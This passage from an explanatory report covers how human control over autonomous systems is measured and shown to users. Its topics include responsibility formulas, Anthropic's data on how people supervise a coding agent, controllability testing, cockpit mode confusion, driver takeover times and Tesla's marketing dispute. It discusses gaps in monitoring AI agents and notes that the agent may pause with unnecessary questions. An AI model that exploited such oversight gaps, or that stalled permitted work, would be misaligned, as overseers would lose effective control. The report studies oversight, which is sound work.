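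The supervisor's share also depends on the mix of recommendations. If the software recommends sending 95% of the time and she still overrules each kind of recommendation 10% of the time, 86% of deliveries go out. H(Z) falls to 0.584 and her share rises to 0.80, although she overrules the software as often as before. Two hospitals should therefore not compare their shares unless their robots face a similar mix of cases.

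Small samples also make measurements of control uncertain. If a supervisor accepts 100 recommendations in a row, the true rate at which she departs from them could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With evenly mixed recommendations, her share of control could be anything from 0 to 0.19.

### Why a better machine leaves less for the human

Douer and Meyer used the formula to analyse a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who decides whether to engage. The operator and the machine observe different properties of each object. Both have a detection sensitivity, which measures how well they can tell targets from similar non-targets. The operator knows how good the machine is and combines both sources of information as well as possible.

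If the operator and the machine's designers value the outcomes the same way, the operator's share depends largely on how sensitive the machine is relative to the operator. The share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive, close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive, and almost 100% when it is less than a third as sensitive.

The operator can overrule the machine in all these cases, but a rational operator has less reason to do so when the machine is better. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies that keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may take the blame for outcomes they contributed very little to. They think people make a significant difference only when they bring something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. At the hospital, a direct line to the wards would therefore increase the supervisor's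 share more than a second approval screen would.

The share was the same whether the operator had to approve an engagement or could only abort it, because the model leaves out time and has the operator make a decision in every case. If the operator misses a message, the difference between approval and veto matters a great deal, as it did for the robots at the blocked corridors.

### What the share misses

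The formula measures how unpredictable a person makes the outcome, not how well the person decides. Each of the five supervisors in the table can overrule any recommendation. The software recommends sending and holding equally often.

| What the supervisor does | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything unread | 0 |
| Checks everything, and accepts it because the software is always right | 0 |
| Departs from each recommendation 10% of the time | 0.47 |
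| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the software recommends | 0 |

The coin-tosser gets the highest possible share because knowing the software's recommendation doesn't help predict her decision. The contrary supervisor changes every outcome but gets a share of zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision. The formula also cannot distinguish the careful supervisor from the careless one until the software makes a mistake.

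Douer and Meyer's analysis contains a milder version of the coin toss. When the human and the machine are about equally sensitive, the human's share is 40% to 60% if both are good at the task and 60% to 80% if both are bad. The share also rises when the operator and the machine's designers value outcomes very differently. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, a large difference in values raised the share from under 10% to 40% to 50%. The operator had more influence because the machine was designed around someone else's priorities, which is a failure of tracking from the operator's point of view.

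A regulator should not set a minimum share of recommendations that staff must reject, because a company could comply by making its software worse or by telling staff to reject one recommendation in ten at random.

The clinic would have another problem with its purchasing agent, which only recommends buying. If the manager rejects 10% of the drafts at random, a calculation based on "buy" or "don't buy" gives her a share of 1, because a recommendation that never varies cannot help predict her decision. If she rejects none, the outcome never varies either, and the formula divides zero by zero. The clinic would have to describe each recommendation in more detail, for example by product and supplier, and her share would depend on which details it chose.

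Douer and Meyer describe an older measure of responsibility for a single event, but reject it for this purpose. It gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference. The manager who approves everything scores 1 on every order because the agent could not have bought the goods without her click, so N is 0. Her score under Douer and Meyer's formula is at or near 0 if the approvals are automatic and the orders vary. The older measure reflects the power she had and the formula reflects how much she used it, but neither measures whether she understood what she was approving.

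Douer and Meyer call their model an initial step. It requires stable behaviour over time, so it suits experienced operators better than those still learning. A follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), presents its results as a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation to future work. The share is most useful as a warning, because a value near zero gives a hospital good reason to find out whether its supervisor is checking anything.

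### Counting interventions

Simpler measures count what people do. An intervention rate is the number of times people step in per trip, hour or task. Companies like to see it fall, but a low rate can mean that the machine rarely needs help, that nobody is watching, or that the person watching cannot step in.

To tell these apart, the hospital also needs to know how many trips needed an intervention. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips in January and 20 of them go wrong. Supervisors stop 10 trips, 8 of which were going wrong. In June, after an update, 5 trips in 1,000 go wrong and supervisors stop 4, of which 2 were going wrong. The intervention rate fell from 1% to 0.4%, but supervisors caught 40% of the bad trips in both months. The robot has improved, while the supervisors are no better or worse at noticing its errors.

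The hospital can calculate the 40% only if someone later discovers the trips that went wrong without anyone noticing at the time. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch.

### How long a robot can run alone

Robotics researchers use "neglect time" for how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Together with the time a person needs to deal with each request for help, it gives an upper limit on how many robots one person can look after:

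N = (neglect time + attention time) / attention time

If a robot runs for 18 minutes alone and then needs 2 minutes of help, one supervisor can look after at most 10, and only if no two need help at the same time. If each needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the ten will need it at once about 26% of the time, even before any queue builds up. With five robots, the figure is about 8%.

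Robots in one building do not fail independently. If a lift breaks down and all ten robots call for help, the last one waits 18 minutes. Remote assistants for driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale, because a power cut that knocks out a city's traffic lights could make dozens of cars ask for advice at once. A company that reports only its average number of vehicles per assistant leaves out the longest wait, which is what matters to a passenger stuck in a junction.

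A long neglect time is also ambiguous. It may mean that the robot works well alone, or that it seldom detects its own mistakes. A high number of vehicles per assistant may likewise mean that the vehicles work well or that the assistants are overworked.

### How people supervise a coding agent

AI agents leave detailed records of what they and their users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI models between late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and others from agents that customers had built on the models. A "turn" is the period from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, and a "tool call" is a single instance of an agent using a tool.

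| Measure | Finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns began at under 25 minutes in October 2025 and at over 45 minutes in January 2026 | A faster model finishes sooner without having less freedom |
| Automatic approval of all actions | Used in about 20% of sessions by newer users, and in over 40% by people with 750 sessions | Whether the user is still watching |
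| Interruptions | About 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones | Whether the user caught an error or lost patience |
| Interventions per session | Fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among Anthropic's own staff between August and December | Whether people needed to step in less or noticed less |
| Human involvement in customers' agents | 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, 67% on highly complex ones | Whether the person's involvement changed anything |
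| Irreversible actions by customers' agents | 0.8% of tool calls | Whether anyone approved those particular actions |

Anthropic's default setting requires approval for every action. Experienced users approve less and interrupt more, so in Baum and Laux's terms they are moving from gate to switch. Anthropic plausibly interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that these users are still actively monitoring the agent. However, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate shows that users are present some of the time, but it doesn't measure how many serious errors they let through.

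The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it asked the user to choose between approaches. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The length of a turn in Claude Code is how long the agent runs before stopping, which is easily mistaken for a measure of capability. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but that figure describes how hard the tasks are for people. The longest turns also grew smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that people may have been learning to trust the agent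 with more.

The figures for irreversible actions and human involvement do not show how often the two overlapped, so they may be less reassuring than they look. In the sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. These percentages are consistent with a person having approved all of the 8,000 irreversible actions or none of them. Claude classified the calls and had no access to reviews elsewhere in a customer's business. The most useful number for a clinic or a regulator would be the share of irreversible actions that nobody approved beforehand.

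In 2025, Cihon and colleagues proposed another method, which scores an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that connects the model to its tools, without running it. An inspector could establish that the clinic's payment tool rejects large orders that lack approval, which usage data cannot guarantee. But the inspector could not learn from the code that the manager approves every draft in three seconds.

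### Testing whether the controls work

All these measures assume that the system responds when a person steps in. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to present its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

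Testing therefore begins with a list of states. For the hospital robot, these might include travelling, waiting for a lift, handing over medicine and standing still after a stop. The specification recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations. It classes uncertain states as unsafe, so a robot that cannot determine its location would count as unsafe even if it is standing harmlessly in a corridor.

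ISO/IEC divides the checks into verification, which uses functional and non-functional tests, and validation, which can also be retrospective. A functional test of the robot might check that the stop command works from every state, including halfway into a lift. A non-functional test might measure how long stopping takes. The specification also covers transferring control between controllers, which should ideally happen within reasonable limits of time, energy and complexity. The hospital would want to know whether, at any point during a handover to the remote operator, neither she nor the robot is steering.

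The specification defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because communication has failed. Suppose the hospital robot loses Wi-Fi while heading for the wrong ward. The remote operator can no longer stop it, but a visitor can still stop it by touching it. The specification defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent, so whether the robot is out of control depends on whether the visitor counts as one. The hospital should therefore decide in advance who is authorised, and test each person's controls separately.

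As with Feng and colleagues' levels, a pass does not establish that a human has control, because "another external agent" can be a machine. ISO/IEC accordingly describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight. To test the oversight as well, the hospital could send a robot towards the wrong ward during an ordinary shift and measure the time from its wrong turn until a supervisor stops it. Timing from the wrong turn, rather than from when she presses the button, includes the time she takes to notice.

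## How can a system show its users what they still control?

A supervisor can notice that the hospital robot has taken a wrong turn only if she knows where it was supposed to go. At any moment, the user of an autonomous system needs to know what the system is doing, what it will not do, what the user must do, and how soon any of this may change. Here are possible answers for the Level 3 motorway feature and for the clinic's purchasing agent, which now saves non-refundable orders as drafts.

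| The user must know | Motorway feature | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine is doing | Steering, braking and watching the road | Comparing glove prices |
| What it will not do | Drive in heavy rain or beyond the motorway | Place a non-refundable order by itself |
| What the user must do | Stay ready to take over | Approve or reject each draft |
| How soon this may change | The motorway ends in 4 km, or two minutes at 120 km/h | The next returnable order goes out at 5 pm |

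The information in the second row is hard to display because it concerns things that are not happening. Pilots have also made some of their worst mistakes in this area.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Mode confusion is a user's false belief about what the machine is doing or who is in charge of a task. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine behaves, so the same user action can have different effects in different modes. Early research on the problem dealt with devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. Aircraft automation can also change modes by itself, for example when the plane reaches a set altitude.

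In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long scenario in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, is still driving the engines towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle. The other four disconnected it at once, though one of them did not know why it mattered.

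Later in the flight, the researchers simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides the descent. The related symbols disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to announce a problem.

They also described a crash at Bangalore in which the pilot had selected a lower altitude, normally a harmless step. Because the plane was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the selection triggered a mode that left the engines at idle. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact.

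### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flying as Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport, and three passengers died. The NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, describes the approach in its summary, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The plane was too high for the approach, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. But the plane was below the altitude set in the system, so the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to "HOLD", a mode in which it does not control speed. The pilot, the instructor and the observer all failed to notice the change.

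The pilot believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in hold, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). He later told investigators he was "astonished" it had not maintained the plane's speed, FlightGlobal reported. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until below 100 feet, by which point the plane was no longer able to.

The captain had a reason to believe this. If a pilot disconnects the 777's autothrottle completely and the plane gets too slow, the autothrottle turns itself back on and adds power. Informa Markets reports that the captain had seen this in simulator training. But the autothrottle does not do this when it is still connected and in HOLD, so a pilot who left it on had less protection against low speed than one who had switched it off. The word "HOLD" probably added to the confusion, since a pilot could take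 it to mean that the system was holding the speed.

Accounts of his training conflict. Informa Markets writes that neither Asiana's training nor Boeing's manuals mentioned the exception, while UPI reports that two pilots from his class remembered an instructor warning them about it. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes. The contributing factors it listed included the system's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. FlightGlobal reports that other 777 and 787 pilots had misunderstood the same interaction.

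The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the US aviation regulator to require better training on the autothrottle's modes, including a demonstration of when it does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to make such interfaces more intuitive, and for mandatory alerts when a plane has too little speed and height for its situation. The alert is the most robust of these measures because it does not rely on the pilot knowing the autothrottle's mode, so even a pilot who has misunderstood the HOLD mode can understand a warning that the plane is too slow.

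### How quickly drivers take over

Car drivers have far less training than pilots, and a Level 3 feature may require them to take over while they are watching a film. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event that required a response, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

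The team also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of one change.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something, with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
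| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect. A single practice run produces a large gain, which is a concern because real drivers may get their first request months after buying the car, without having practised.

The top row shows that takeover time is partly a choice. People with more time use more of it, so a fast takeover may only mean that the driver felt rushed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives recommended time budgets (the time a car gives the driver to take over) ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. It also warns against very long budgets, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

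Liang and colleagues would replace the fixed budget with an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Across studies that recommended a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. The buffer is most of the total because a driver who has started to steer still has to deal with whatever caused the takeover request. The formula is sensible, but it requires the car to predict how long this driver will take today, and methods that use the driver's gaze or mental state are still experimental.

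Average takeover times also obscure how long the slowest drivers need. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-urgent takeovers, according to Claims Journal (2017). The slowest driver took more than twice the 10 seconds that UN rules normally guarantee for automated lane keeping.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 experiments used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds. That average may reflect the drivers more than any difference between real cars and simulators, since someone testing a car for its maker is probably more alert than a customer who is reading.

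### Touching the wheel is not the same as knowing what is happening

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed the separate steps of a takeover. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator, in groups that drove manually, monitored the automation, read or played Tetris. These are the times by which 90% of the highly distracted drivers had completed each step.

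| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Some drivers were therefore in charge of the car for several seconds before they knew how fast they were going or what was behind them. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres per second. A 10-second allowance is enough for most people to take the wheel but, judging by their glances, not to understand the traffic. Glances are an imperfect measure of awareness because a driver can look in a mirror without taking anything in, but they do show which drivers have not looked.

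The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) analysed data from 87 people at two simulators. Researchers told participants to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe". Participants took a little over 3 seconds on average when they had nothing else to do, and about 5 seconds when they had a handheld phone. One person reading a magazine took 24.4 seconds. Very few participants checked the mirrors.

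Many participants started driving without properly stopping what they had been doing. Some held on to a pen, kept eating, or kept glancing at a phone that was still playing the music from Tetris. Among those using a handheld phone, only 12% at University College London had stopped the game and put the phone away, compared with 83% at Loughborough University.

The two sites used different handover procedures, which may explain part of this gap. In London, touching the wheel or pedals was enough to take over. In Loughborough, participants had to say "Ready to drive", and a researcher then gave them control. Having to say they were ready may have prompted people to put the phone down first, while delaying the takeover by less than a second on average. But only 24 of the 87 people were in Loughborough and the simulators also differed, so the idea is promising but still needs to be tested in an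 experiment.

### Lights, sounds, vibration and attention checks

A takeover request can be a light or message, a sound, a vibration in the seat or wheel, or a combination of these. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request, though few experiments made either comparison. A driver who is looking at a phone can miss a symbol on the dashboard but will usually hear a tone.

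One experiment compared all the combinations. The figures are average takeover times from Yoon and colleagues (2019), as Liang and colleagues report them.

| Request | During a phone call | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration only | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound only | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
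| Sound and vibration | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Drivers responded faster to pairs of signals than to single signals, and a third signal added nothing. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, whose times typically varied by about a second around each average. A second signal is still worth adding in case the driver cannot hear or is looking away. These signals only get the driver's attention. Understanding the situation takes longer, and to help with that the car also has to explain its request, for example with "Roadworks ahead, slow to 50". The Department for Transport study recommends clearer information of this kind, after finding that some people looked at the car's display for an explanation.

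At Level 2, the driver has to keep watching the road, so the car must detect and correct inattention long before any takeover. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven manufacturers' systems from around 2017. Most inferred attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's escalated through at least five stages after its first warning, while Infiniti's appeared not to react to inattention.

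IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports how such reminders affected drivers' behaviour over a month. The IIHS, a US research body funded by insurers, worked with MIT to study 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla whose Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. Together they received 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, roughly one every three miles. For about half the warnings, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel.

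Between the first week and the fourth, escalated warnings fell by 64% per 1,000 miles, but first reminders rose by 26%. Around the reminders, drivers also spent more time looking away from the road or with both hands off the wheel. They had learned to nudge the wheel, which was what the system measured. The fall in escalated warnings was therefore not evidence of better drivers, though a manufacturer could present it that way.

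The study was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases in which Autopilot locked the driver out. A parallel study of 29 people driving Volvos also found more eating, grooming and use of electronics with the automation on. A camera that follows the driver's eyes would be harder to fool than a steering sensor, but it can only detect where a person is looking. Cabrall and colleagues list the more radical option of not giving people the job of supervising automation. Fewer than about 5% of the studies they surveyed recommended it.

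### Level numbers and stated duties

A short label such as "Level 3" could establish the driver's duties before the trip starts, but the driver has to learn what it means and remember that it applies to one feature, not the whole car. Other scales make this harder because the same number can mean different duties. The user of a Level 4 driving feature may sleep, but on the scale that names levels after the user's role, the user of a level 4 AI agent has to approve its consequential actions.

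If a label states the duty, such as "You must watch the road", drivers don't have to learn a scale. The label can also change when the driver switches features. But the wording has to be specific. The manufacturers that Cabrall and colleagues compared mostly told drivers to be "in control", "mindful" or "ready". A driver with one hand on the wheel who is also looking at a phone could sincerely claim to be mindful. Mercedes was more precise and named speed, braking and staying in the lane.

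The UK simulator study gives some indirect support for precise wording. It concluded that participants had interpreted "ready and safe" differently, and recommended explicit instructions to put other activities away. The Tesla drivers show the limits of wording. Autopilot's message told them to apply a slight turning force to the wheel, which they did, often without watching the road any more closely. Even when a label calls for attention, drivers will learn to do what the car checks for, which in this case was force on the wheel.

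None of these experiments compared a level number with a stated duty. Researchers could test this directly by showing people one label or the other and asking whether they may read, sleep or take their hands off the wheel, and what they must do when it starts to rain. Common sense strongly supports stating duties, but it also led to the mistaken assumption that a driver with a hand on the wheel was paying attention.

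### What an AI agent should show

Mode confusion can happen in an office too. Suppose the clinic's manager believes that the purchasing agent is saving non-refundable orders as drafts, but a colleague has switched it to buying them. If the screen shows the same list of products in both modes, she won't find out until the invoice arrives. She could see the mode before she clicks if the button were marked "Save draft" in one mode and "Buy now, no returns" in the other.

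Developers have four common ways to keep the user informed, and each can fail.

| Display | What it offers the manager | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plan shown before the work starts | A chance to correct the aim cheaply | A product sells out and the agent departs from the plan |
| Approval prompt | A decision on one order | She clears prompts without reading them |
| Warning before an irreversible step | Notice that this is the last chance to stop | It appears on every order, so it stops standing out |
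| Activity log | A record of what the agent did | Nobody opens it until the return period is over |

The evidence from cars and cockpits applies to these displays only by analogy, but the Tesla drivers' skill at clearing reminders is a reason to avoid frequent prompts. It would be better to prompt users only about orders that are large, unusual or non-refundable, and to begin each prompt with the reason for it.

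The prompt also has to give the manager enough information to decide. "Approve order for $180?" gives her almost nothing to check. A better prompt would be "40 boxes of gloves for $180, no returns; 35 boxes in stock, about five weeks' supply; nothing will be ordered unless you approve." From this she can see that the order can wait and what happens if she does nothing.

The problem of Sarter and Woods's missing symbols can also arise in an office. If the agent loses access to the stock records, it may stop proposing orders, which looks the same to users as having enough stock. A line such as "Stock last checked on Tuesday at 14:00" would make the failure visible.

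An AI agent has an advantage over a car when it hands back a task, because it can usually wait. A car at 120 km/h keeps moving while the driver responds, but a half-finished order for gloves can stay on hold until the manager has read how the agent got there. Designers lose this advantage if they copy the car's countdown, for example by having the agent place the order automatically when she hasn't answered within a minute.

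Each of these displays should be tested to see whether it works. The clinic, for example, could plant ten wrong orders among 200 drafts, try two versions of the prompt on comparable groups of staff, and count how many errors each group rejects. It should repeat the test after a month, because the Tesla drivers' behaviour changed over four weeks and a one-afternoon trial would not have shown this.

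### Telling everyone else

People other than the user also have to work out who is controlling a machine. When a car is driving itself, a pedestrian may wait for eye contact with a driver who is reading a book, and a police officer may stop that driver for reading even though the law allows it. Marker lamps on the outside of the car could show both of them that it is driving itself. The UN has no settled rule on these lamps yet. UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*, a status report to the UN vehicle forum, still listed them as an ongoing task in June 2026.

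A lamp would help the police officer more than the pedestrian. The officer needs to know whether the person in the driver's seat has to be driving. The pedestrian needs to know whether the car has detected them and will stop, which a lamp that only means "automated" does not show. It might even mislead pedestrians who assume that self-driving cars always yield. Regulators would also have to decide when the lamp goes out. If it goes out as soon as the driver takes the wheel, Kuehn and colleagues' timings suggest that some drivers will not look in a mirror for about another five seconds, while other road users treat them as fully alert.

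Remote operators are harder to notice than drivers. A robotaxi passenger may assume that the software decided to proceed when a remote assistant had told the car to. A visitor who talks to the hospital robot may not realise that someone in another city can hear. The owner of a home robot might undress in front of its camera without realising that a stranger could be watching.

People near the machine need a live signal that a person has connected remotely, and they need to be able to tell it apart from the signal for normal operation. A sentence in the terms of service that "staff may assist remotely" discloses only that this can happen. People also need to know whether the remote person is watching, advising or steering. A passenger stuck at a junction would ask an adviser for different help than a remote driver, and a homeowner may accept advice from someone who sees only a floor plan but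 refuse a live video feed. UN Regulation No. 185 leaves most of these remote roles undefined, which makes it difficult to require a standard signal for each.

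## What may sellers say about how autonomous a product is?

Buyers see a product's name and advertisements before they see its displays. If the name suggests that a Level 2 car drives itself, the car's warnings have to correct a belief the seller created. Regulators in California, Britain and China have each restricted such names in a different way.

### What a name changes

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes the best-known evidence, a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. The survey covered five Level 2 systems then on sale: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and ProPilot Assist (Nissan). Each participant got two of the names at random, with no brand or description, and said which activities would be safe while each system was on.

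Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Only 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names. Many more people also thought it would be safe to read a book or send a text with Autopilot than with the others.

The survey withheld the brand, but people had already heard about Autopilot, so their answers reflect its reputation as well as its name. Names can also make a system seem less capable than it is. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it tracked their gaze with a camera. Yet fewer people thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot.

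The survey measured beliefs about a name, which may not predict what owners do. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a later survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems.

| System | Users comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving | Designed for long hands-free driving |
|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 53% | Yes |
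| Autopilot | 42% | No |
| ProPILOT Assist | 12% | No |

Autopilot no longer comes first. Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. The survey relied on what owners said about themselves, and it cannot separate the effect of the name from the effects of the design, the advertising or the kind of person who buys each car.

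The case for regulating names therefore rests on how they influence what people expect of a system they have never used. Neither survey shows that changing the name alone would change how anyone drives. Regular users also learn from the car, as the Tesla drivers did when they discovered that nudging the wheel cleared the reminders. Even an accurate name leaves a lot out. In another IIHS study, 80 people watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes. Most could not work out what was happening when the car ahead was still too far away for the system to detect, even if they had just been trained on the display.

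### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can stop a company from selling cars in the state. It was slow to use that power against Tesla, which introduced the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" in 2016. Two campaign groups complained in a letter to the DMV that neither it nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had acted on their request to investigate Autopilot's marketing, which they had made more than a year earlier (Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, 2019).

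The DMV opened an investigation in May 2021 and filed a first complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). In November 2023 the DMV filed the accusations that went to a hearing. They concerned the two names and a sentence on Tesla's website describing a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

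Tesla replied that the DMV had known about both names for years and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also argued that California's advertising rules restricted truthful speech, which the First Amendment protects. An administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). At the five-day hearing in July 2025, Tesla also claimed a right to a jury, the Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025) reported.

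In a proposed decision of 20 November 2025, the judge found both names misleading. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* quotes the findings that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge concluded that a reasonable consumer would probably believe the car could travel safely without a driver's constant attention.

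California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the DMV adopted these findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

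Tesla is still contesting the finding. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It argues that the DMV never proved that any consumer was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without receiving repeated warnings (heise, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). Tesla had earlier said that "not one single customer came forward" (Weedston, 2025, *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags "autopilot" as misleading*).

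The dispute is over whether a regulator must find people who were misled or only show that the words would probably mislead them. Requiring proof that customers were confused is a poor test when the confusion can kill, and a driver who misunderstands the name may never realize it. There is also some evidence of actual confusion. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla's marketing, reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

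Buyers have had less success than the DMV. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue Tesla together over a statement on its website that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. The court held that they could not show that every buyer had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not address whether the statement was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

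### Britain's eight reserved words

Britain is restricting how sellers may use certain words before self-driving vehicles arrive. From 7 January 2027, sellers may use eight terms only for vehicles that the government has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves safely and legally. The terms are "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous", "automated", "drive itself", "drive autonomously", "autonomous driving" and "automated driving".

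The restriction also covers other grammatical forms, such as "drives itself". The Department for Transport's draft *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) restrict "automated" and "autonomous" only when they describe a vehicle as a whole. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that a carmaker may therefore still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", as long as the advertisement does not suggest that the car drives itself.

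Section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence for a business to use a reserved term to promote or supply a vehicle, or equipment such as software, to people in Great Britain who might use it on the road. The offence applies wherever in the world the business is. A spelling close enough to be mistaken for a reserved term counts as that term. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both, and managers who consented to the offence or allowed it through neglect are also guilty.

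An accused business has three possible defences:

- The term had nothing to do with automation and nobody could reasonably have thought it did.
- The business aimed the term only at people outside Great Britain and took all reasonable precautions to keep it from people there or to make clear that it was not meant for them.
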